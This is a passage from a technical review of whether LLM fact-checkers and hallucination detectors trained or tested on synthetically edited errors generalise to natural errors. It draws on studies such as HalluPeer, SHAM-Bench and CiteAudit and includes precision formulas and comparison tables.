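*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) shows that rewording the text around an edit can make the edit harder for LLM judges to detect. Kaliutau changed one detail in each of 80 passages, for instance "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four LLM judges compared each altered passage with the original and decided whether it preserved the meaning. In a second version, an LLM had also reworded everything except the altered sentence. The judges wrongly approved between 0% and 45% of the passages without the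 rewording and between 23% and 79% with it.

Judges apparently reject a change much more easily when it is isolated than when the passage is also reworded. Inattention can't fully explain this, because one judge approved a passage while mentioning its "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". A checklist of things to compare reduced wrong approvals to at most one each for three judges, and to 19 of 80 for the fourth.

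The experiment's harmless examples only had a heading added, and none were reworded throughout while keeping their meaning. It is therefore unclear whether the checklist made the judges more accurate or just more likely to reject rewritten passages. With the checklist, one judge accepted only 90% of the harmless headings, which suggests it became somewhat more likely to reject any change. A review of 24 reworded passages also found a possible further change of meaning in 20, so the rewording wasn't always neutral.

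Neutral edits therefore need as much checking as the edits that remove support. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two LLMs checked the neutral "placebo" edits used to test classifiers that read a model's internal states. One accepted 88% to 97% of the placebos. The other accepted only 44% to 72%, often because it labeled a synonym as changing the meaning or making the text less fluent. In one dataset, the placebos were also smaller than the real edits. If that happens in a verification dataset, the size of the edit can still reveal the label.

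### Artifacts that remain

If neutral edits only paraphrase, false facts still appear only in the negatives, so a model can identify the negatives by their conflict with its prior knowledge. A dataset builder can avoid this by using neutral edits that change a fact the claim doesn't depend on. For a claim about the 5-kilogram carry-on limit, the neutral edit could lower the checked-bag limit from 50 kilograms to 40, which makes the document false while it still supports the claim.

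This creates another clue, because the edit is in the sentence the claim is about in negatives and somewhere else in positives. A verifier could learn to find the relevant sentence and judge only whether it has been edited. Neither a document-only nor a claim-only classifier would detect this, because the clue depends on both texts. Mixing the two kinds of neutral edit helps, since paraphrases change the relevant sentence in positives too.

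Near-copies are harder to fix. RAG systems often repeat a document's wording, so after a small edit to the document, the claim may differ from a sentence by only one word. Flagging these near-matches requires comparing the texts, but it is a much narrower skill than noticing that a system has misread a passage. Paraphrasing the relevant sentence in both positive and negative examples would make the mismatch less obvious.

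A positive and its neutrally edited version share the same claim, so any difference in the flag rate comes from the edit. The comparison between edited and natural negatives is less conclusive because the two groups have different claims and different kinds of error, and neutral edits can't remove those differences. If a verifier catches 92% of the edited negatives and 50% of the natural ones, it may be detecting the editing, or the natural errors may be harder to detect.

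## Whether results on edited data carry over to natural errors

Even with correct labels and no artifacts, a verifier's score on edited data can differ from its performance in use. The cause is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the test data and the data the verifier is later used on.

Errors can be rarer in real use than in the test data. Half of CiteCheck's test examples are negative, but only about 9% of its RAG system's statements are unsupported. The kinds of errors can also differ, for instance if an editor mostly swaps details while the real system mostly gets comparisons wrong. People can also define "unsupported" differently. One annotator accepts that six green jackets mean six Masters victories, while a company with a stricter policy rejects the same claim when checking it against the same article.

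Let $x$ be a claim paired with its document, and let $y$ be the pair's label. Rarer errors change $P(y)$, the share of negatives. Different kinds of error change $P(x \mid y)$, the mix of examples within each label, and the mix of supported claims can change too. A different labeling rule changes $P(y \mid x)$, the label a given pair receives.

### From a balanced test to the precision of flags

Let $p$ be the natural error rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. The verifier rightly flags a share $pd$ of all claims and wrongly flags a share $(1-p)f$, so

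$$\text{precision of flags}=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

Dividing the right flags by the wrong ones separates the verifier from its surroundings:

$$\frac{\text{right flags}}{\text{wrong flags}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d}{f}.$$

The verifier affects only $d/f$. When errors are rare, $p/(1-p)$ is tiny, and only a very low false alarm rate can make up for it. With a detection rate of 90%, the precision is:

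| Natural error rate | False alarm rate 10% | False alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 9% | 47% | 90% |
| 1.7% | 13% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 31% |

Someone with only a balanced test can still calculate these figures, from the formula or by reweighting the examples. For an error rate of 9%, each negative gets a weight of 0.18 and each positive a weight of 1.82. But reweighting doesn't change the measured values of $d$ and $f$, so it corrects only for how rare errors are.

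Suppose the verifier in the "10%" column checks 10,000 claims, 900 of them unsupported. It catches 810 and raises 910 false alarms, as reweighting predicts. If the natural errors are of harder kinds and it catches only 60% of them, the 810 falls to 540. Suppose instead that the company rejects 500 claims that meet the dataset's standard for support, which brings the number of unsupported claims to 1,400. The verifier flags 10% of those 500, the same rate as for other claims that meet the dataset's standard, so it catches 50 more, or 860 of the 1,400.

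| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Rarer errors | 90% | 10% | 47% |
| Rarer and harder errors | 60% | 10% | 37% |
| Rarer errors and a stricter rule | 61% | 10% | 50% |

Reweighting gives the second row regardless of which of the last three rows is true. Under the stricter rule, precision rises slightly, but the verifier misses 39% of what the company considers errors.

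### Injected errors in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* allows a direct comparison between injected and natural errors. It covers 38,063 reviews of papers submitted to the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. LLMs and human experts listed 205 types of error under nine headings, such as wrong numbers, exaggeration and misattributed results. An LLM matches each type with review sentences where it would look natural, so a wrong number goes into a sentence about experiments rather than one about clarity. Qwen3-32B then rewrites the sentence and checks that its meaning differs from the original. It doesn't check the new sentence against the paper, so some rewritten sentences may still be true of the paper.

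This experiment modifies the claims, which are in the review, and leaves the paper genuine. Training on edited documents raises a different problem, because the verifier is then used on genuine ones. The natural errors in this experiment also come from human reviewers rather than from a RAG system. A good result therefore shows that training on altered claims can help find real mistakes, but it is only indirect evidence about altered documents.

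For the natural test, two experts compared 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output. They found errors in 20 reviews, or 1.7%. The trained detectors were trained only on synthetic errors in ICLR reviews. The other models received instructions but no such training.

| Verifier | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
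| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 16 | 264 (23.1%) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 (34.0%) | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

The trained Qwen3-32B caught every error, but only 20 of its 272 flags were correct. *HalluPeer* emphasizes the improvement in detection over the untrained model, but that improvement comes from just one review. The clearer benefit is that the trained model raised 85 fewer false alarms, a difference far larger than chance would explain.

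With 20 errors, the detection rates are very uncertain. The trained Qwen3-32B caught all 20, which gives a 95% interval of 83% to 100%, and Claude caught 17, which gives 62% to 97%. If the two were equally good, one model would still catch all three of the errors that the other missed a quarter of the time. The difference in false alarms is beyond doubt. Qwen3-32B raised 249 more than Claude, or 83 for each additional error it caught.

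*HalluPeer* suggests using the trained detector as a first screen and having a person or a stronger model check what it flags. That would cut the reading by 77%. But if the stronger model were Claude, it would probably reject the same three errors again.

### What the synthetic test predicted

Qwen3-32B, trained on the same data and tested on synthetic errors in NeurIPS reviews, had a detection rate of 85% and an accuracy of 86%. If half of the reviews contained errors, the false alarm rate was $1-(2\times0.86-0.85)$, or 13%. The reported precision of 87% implies the same figure.

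Putting 85%, 13% and an error rate of 1.7% into the formula gives a precision of about 10%, compared with the actual 7%. Most of the drop from 87% was therefore predictable from the rarity of errors alone. Reweighting would have predicted the workload much less accurately, giving about 165 flags instead of 272.

The rise in false alarms from 13% to 22% could mean that the detector flagged real reviews more readily but was still as good at telling good reviews from bad. In the model with two normal curves used earlier for DeepSeek-v3, the synthetic results put the curves about 2.2 standard deviations apart. A detector with that separation and a 22% false alarm rate would catch about 92% of errors, and it would catch all 20 in a sample about 18% of the time, so the results are consistent with unchanged ability.

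The supported reviews may partly explain this. Before inserting errors, *HalluPeer*'s pipeline selected reviews whose main points agreed with the meta-review, the summary that accompanies the final decision. The natural test included reviews of all kinds. Some real reviewers also repeat exaggerated claims from the paper itself, and the detector flags these claims as invented by the reviewer.

Errors that the blind expert readers missed could also have inflated the false alarm rate, but a separate check makes this less likely. Experts inspected 200 consecutive flags from a larger set of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed 11, or 5.5%, close to the 7% precision in the main test. If the blind readers had missed many errors, inspecting the flags directly should have confirmed a higher share.

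Some of the confirmed errors look much like edits. One reviewer wrote "phi-3" for a model called Phi-2, and another wrote that a method minimizes a quantity it maximizes. But a detector trained on a list of error types selected these cases, so they can't show how much of the variety in natural errors the list covers. The 20 errors from the blind reading are better evidence of the list's coverage.

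*HalluPeer* also tested whether its detector relied on traits specific to edits by Qwen3-32B, which had made all the edits in its training data. On NeurIPS reviews, a detector trained on that conference had a detection rate of 84.6% for Qwen's edits, 81.2% for edits by Mistral-Small-3.1 and 87.7% for edits by Llama-3.3-70B. On ICLR reviews, the rates were 88.3%, 83.9% and 88.4%. Detection therefore depended little on which model made the edits. All three models used the same list of error types and the same instructions, so the test can't show whether detection depends on that list or those instructions.

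### Detectors that follow their training data

The rarity of errors changes the precision of a given verifier, and their rarity in training data can also affect how often a verifier flags anything. Huang and Lane compared detectors on SHAM-Bench, their collection of nine human-labeled test sets. A detector trained on PsiloQA marked far too many words as errors on test sets where errors were rare. By their count, 96% of PsiloQA's training examples contain an error, compared with four in five for the whole dataset. A detector trained on RAGTruth, where wrong words are scarce, marked too few words on test sets with many errors.

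Their main measure is F1, which combines precision $P$ and detection rate $d$ as $2Pd/(P+d)$. For marking the exact words, the PsiloQA detector scored 0.55 on a set of older summaries with many errors and 0.07 on RAGTruth's question answering. The RAGTruth detector scored 0.84 on RAGTruth's own summaries but 0.36 on the older ones.

These gaps probably exaggerate the difference in reading ability. The scores appear to be averages over examples, and on a clean answer a detector gets full marks if it flags nothing and zero if it flags anything. A detector that rarely flags anything therefore scores well when most answers are clean, even if it finds few errors.

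For a verifier that outputs probabilities, there is a standard correction. If $p_t$ is the error rate in training and $p_u$ the rate in use, the corrected odds that a claim is unsupported are

$$\text{odds in use}=\text{odds from the verifier}\times\frac{p_u/(1-p_u)}{p_t/(1-p_t)}.$$

Suppose a verifier trained on data with 96% errors gives a claim a 90% chance of being unsupported. If the error rate in use is 9%, correcting for the difference lowers that chance to less than 4%. With balanced training data, the same 90% would become about 47%. Like reweighting, this correction assumes that the errors are the same kind as in training, and also that the verifier's probabilities were accurate to begin with.

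Huang and Lane conclude that balancing the two classes isn't enough. They recommend including enough rare types of error and either preserving the error rate expected in use or modeling it explicitly. For a builder with edited data, modeling the error rate seems better, since training on 1.7% negatives would mean discarding most of the edits.

### When synthetic training examples help

SHAM-Bench also contains encouraging evidence for synthetic data. It tested MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter verifier, which was trained partly on synthetic examples, and two detectors trained on RAGTruth's human-labeled errors. On the six test sets that don't come from RAGTruth, the MiniCheck verifier had higher sentence-level F1 scores than LettuceDetect on all six and than the other detector on five. On RAGTruth's question answering data, it scored only 0.47, while the two detectors scored 0.84 and 0.87.

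The detectors have different underlying models, so their results can't be attributed to the training data alone. Still, training on natural errors from one source wasn't clearly better than training on synthetic errors for detecting errors from other sources.

Gains also depend on how good the model already is. In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) had GPT-4o summarize long documents, write supported claims from the summaries, and then change the claims by adding unsupported details or contradictions. They trained two models on 4,000 examples and tested them on a dataset with more synthetic claims, a dataset of claims about financial reports, and UniSummEval, which contains natural errors (402 of 5,299 summary sentences were unsupported). The table shows F1 scores.

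| Model and training | Synthetic claims | Natural summary errors | Financial claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Llama, older human-written examples | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Llama, mixed synthetic examples | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama, both | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no extra training | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen, various synthetic examples | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.62 |

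Llama improved on synthetic and financial claims, especially when its training combined synthetic and human-written examples. Qwen started out stronger and got worse on both. On natural summary errors, Llama got slightly worse with these mixtures and Qwen got slightly better, the opposite of what a builder would have expected from the synthetic results alone. One simpler kind of synthetic training did raise Llama to 0.69 on natural errors. With only 402 negatives, differences of two or three points could be noise.

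Training on both contradicted and unmentioned claims also generally gave better results than training on unmentioned claims alone. This is a reason to doubt CiteCheck's rule against direct contradictions, although its Llama model still did well on natural errors.

Synthetic training data doesn't have to be very clean to be useful. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on about 90,000 examples, roughly two thirds of which contained errors inserted by GPT-4o. When people checked a sample of inserted errors for the test set, only 66% met all the requirements. The detectors nevertheless outscored existing ones on several outside benchmarks, including FaithBench, which contains summaries by modern LLMs.

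### Why realistic errors may not be enough

Making injected errors more like natural ones can fail to improve transfer, even when the resemblance is very close. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) shows this in an experiment that aimed to get small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

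In a fifth of the training solutions, a program replaced up to four correct steps with wrong ones. It followed each wrong step with a note that it was wrong, then the correct step. The models learned to produce the note and the correction, but not the mistake. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues based the injected errors on those that trained models made, such as forgetting to carry a digit. They then drew 10,000 injected errors for each of 100 places where a model had gone wrong. In 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, the draws included the model's exact mistake.

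The training taught the models to recognize injected errors but much less often their own:

| Model and task | Recognized injected errors | Recognized natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two of the three models and not at all for the third. Gemma's fall from 83% to 20% on multiplication is better evidence than the Sudoku result, the most dramatic in the table, because the match between injected and natural errors was measured only for multiplication.

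Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the context in which errors occur. The program put errors in random places, including many where the model would have calculated correctly and could notice the error because its own answer was different. A natural error occurs where the model's own answer is wrong, so the model can't detect it by the same comparison. Even when Qwen2.5 announced a mistake in multiplication, it often repeated the wrong step.

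A separate verifier has an advantage because it won't necessarily make the same mistakes as the system it checks. But if both are LLMs with similar training, the passage about holograms that led one to make an error could easily lead the other to make it too. Edited documents would not reproduce this overlap even if their errors matched natural ones in type and frequency.

### Whether synthetic and natural tests rank verifiers alike

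A synthetic test may be good enough for choosing between verifiers if it ranks them correctly, even if its detection rates are inaccurate. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison of 14 models, the rankings on synthetic and natural errors agreed closely for text but hardly at all for the records of AI agents.

Li and colleagues compared two detectors of errors in optimization models. One checks the whole model in a single pass, and the other, OptArgus, divides the work among several specialized LLM agents. OptArgus did better on both kinds of error:

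| Test | Measure | Single pass | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 484 correct models | No error reported | 48% | 85% |
| 1,266 models with one injected error | First diagnosis names the right broad category | 72% | 77% |
| 1,266 models with one injected error | First diagnosis names the exact type | 34% | 40% |
| 6,292 natural LLM outputs | F1 for detecting any error | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The two detectors rank in the same order on both sets, but that would happen half the time by chance. The scores also measure different things, naming the error in one set and finding it in the other, so they can't show whether natural errors are harder. The natural set is more informative about the mix of errors. Mistakes in the objective (the quantity to maximize or minimize) make up 18 of the 83 types in Li and colleagues' list, about 22%, but 92 of the 2,464 natural error labels, about 4%. A benchmark with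 equal numbers of each type would therefore contain far too many objective errors.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested eight verifiers on fake or faulty references in scientific papers. One test set has 2,500 references that LLMs had altered and 3,586 genuine ones. The other has 467 natural errors and 2,889 genuine references from real manuscripts. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between a verifier's ranks on the two sets, the rank correlation for $n$ verifiers is

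$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For F1, the squared differences add up to 28, which gives 0.67. F1 depends on how common errors are, so balanced accuracy is a fairer basis for the comparison, and it gives only 0.50. With eight verifiers, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Shi and colleagues' own system came first on both sets, but the order below it changed considerably:

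| Verifier | Detection rate, altered | Detection rate, natural | False alarm rate, altered set | False alarm rate, natural set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' system | 97% | 95% | 4% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 78% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 75% | 94% | 26% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67% | 20% | 26% | 26% |

GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on the 3,586 genuine references in the first set but raised 1,379 on the 2,889 in the second. The references in the first set came from clean bibliographic records, while those in real manuscripts are often incomplete or badly formatted. That could explain GPT-5.2's result, but Claude's false alarm rate was lower on the second set than on the first.

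Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe the two sets as consistent, partly because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72.4% of the faulty references in both. Agreement for one verifier is weak evidence when another falls from 67% to 20%. Three models' false alarm rates on the two sets also match surprisingly closely, to a tenth of a percentage point, although chance alone would normally separate them by about a point. The results need confirmation before anyone relies on them as evidence that the sets are consistent or that they differ.

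*HalluPeer* reports results for four verifiers on both synthetic and natural errors in NeurIPS reviews but doesn't compare the two. The table shows each verifier's balanced accuracy on both, assuming that half of the synthetic test examples had errors.

| Verifier | Synthetic errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 88% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 63% | 83% |
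| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 56% | 84% |

The verifier that did best on synthetic errors did worst on natural ones. There were only 20 natural errors, so its last place could be chance, but chance is very unlikely to have erased its 25-point lead over the untrained Qwen3-32B on synthetic errors. The trained Qwen3-32B led its untrained version by 23 points on synthetic errors but by only about 6 on natural ones. Training on edits seems to have made these models much better at detecting this kind of edit, but to have improved their detection of natural errors less.

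The results of the synthetic and natural tests may not be directly comparable. GPT-OSS-120B had a false alarm rate of about 80% in the synthetic test and 33% in the natural one, although the supported reviews in both came from the same conference. The selection of reviews is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the instructions given to the untrained models may also have differed.

### How to test for transfer

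To measure how well results carry over to natural errors, a builder needs a test set drawn at random from the system's ordinary output. Nobody should use this set to choose training data, models or thresholds, and its documents shouldn't appear in the training data, even in edited form.

The same annotators should label the edited and natural examples under the same instructions. Otherwise, a gap in detection rates could come from differences in what the annotators counted as "unsupported". The verifier's future users can then relabel a few hundred pairs to show how far their own rule differs. The labels on natural examples also need checking. In SHAM-Bench, GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 marked errors. Another LLM judged 64% of these to be labeling mistakes, though Huang and Lane did not have people confirm this.

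Results by type of error show where a gap comes from. Let $e_k$ and $n_k$ be the shares of type $k$ among edited and natural errors, and let $d^E_k$ and $d^N_k$ be the detection rates for that type. The difference between the overall rates is

$$d^E-d^N=\sum_k(e_k-n_k)\,d^E_k+\sum_k n_k\,(d^E_k-d^N_k).$$

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of types, and the second is the effect of natural errors being harder within each type. In an invented example:

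| Type | Share of edited errors | Share of natural errors | Edited errors caught | Natural errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | 50% | 20% | 96% | 94% |
| Unmentioned detail | 45% | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| Misreading | 5% | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 92% | 75% |

About 9 of the 17 points come from the mix of error types. The builder could remove those 9 points by weighting the types or by making more edits that imitate misreadings. The other 8 would remain, because natural errors are harder to catch even within the same type. Measuring this difference within types takes a fair number of natural errors. With 100 in total, only 40 would be misreadings, and the margin of error on their 55% would be about 15 points. Kim and colleagues' comparison of bibliography errors had the same weakness.

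Comparing rankings also takes many natural errors. Suppose a group of verifiers has true detection rates that average 80%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A test with 20 errors measures each rate with a standard error of about 9 points. Even if the verifiers ranked identically on edited and natural errors, this noise would reduce the expected correlation to about $\sqrt{64/(64+80)}=0.67$. With 500 natural errors, it would be 0.98. A low correlation on a small natural test is therefore weak evidence against edited data.

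CiteCheck's data would suit a study of whether results on edited documents carry over to natural errors, because its edited and natural negatives come from the same RAG system and are judged by the same standard of support. A researcher could test ten or more verifiers not trained on CiteCheck on 500 edited negatives and 500 natural ones, using the same unedited positives in both tests. It would also be useful to include positives with neutral edits.
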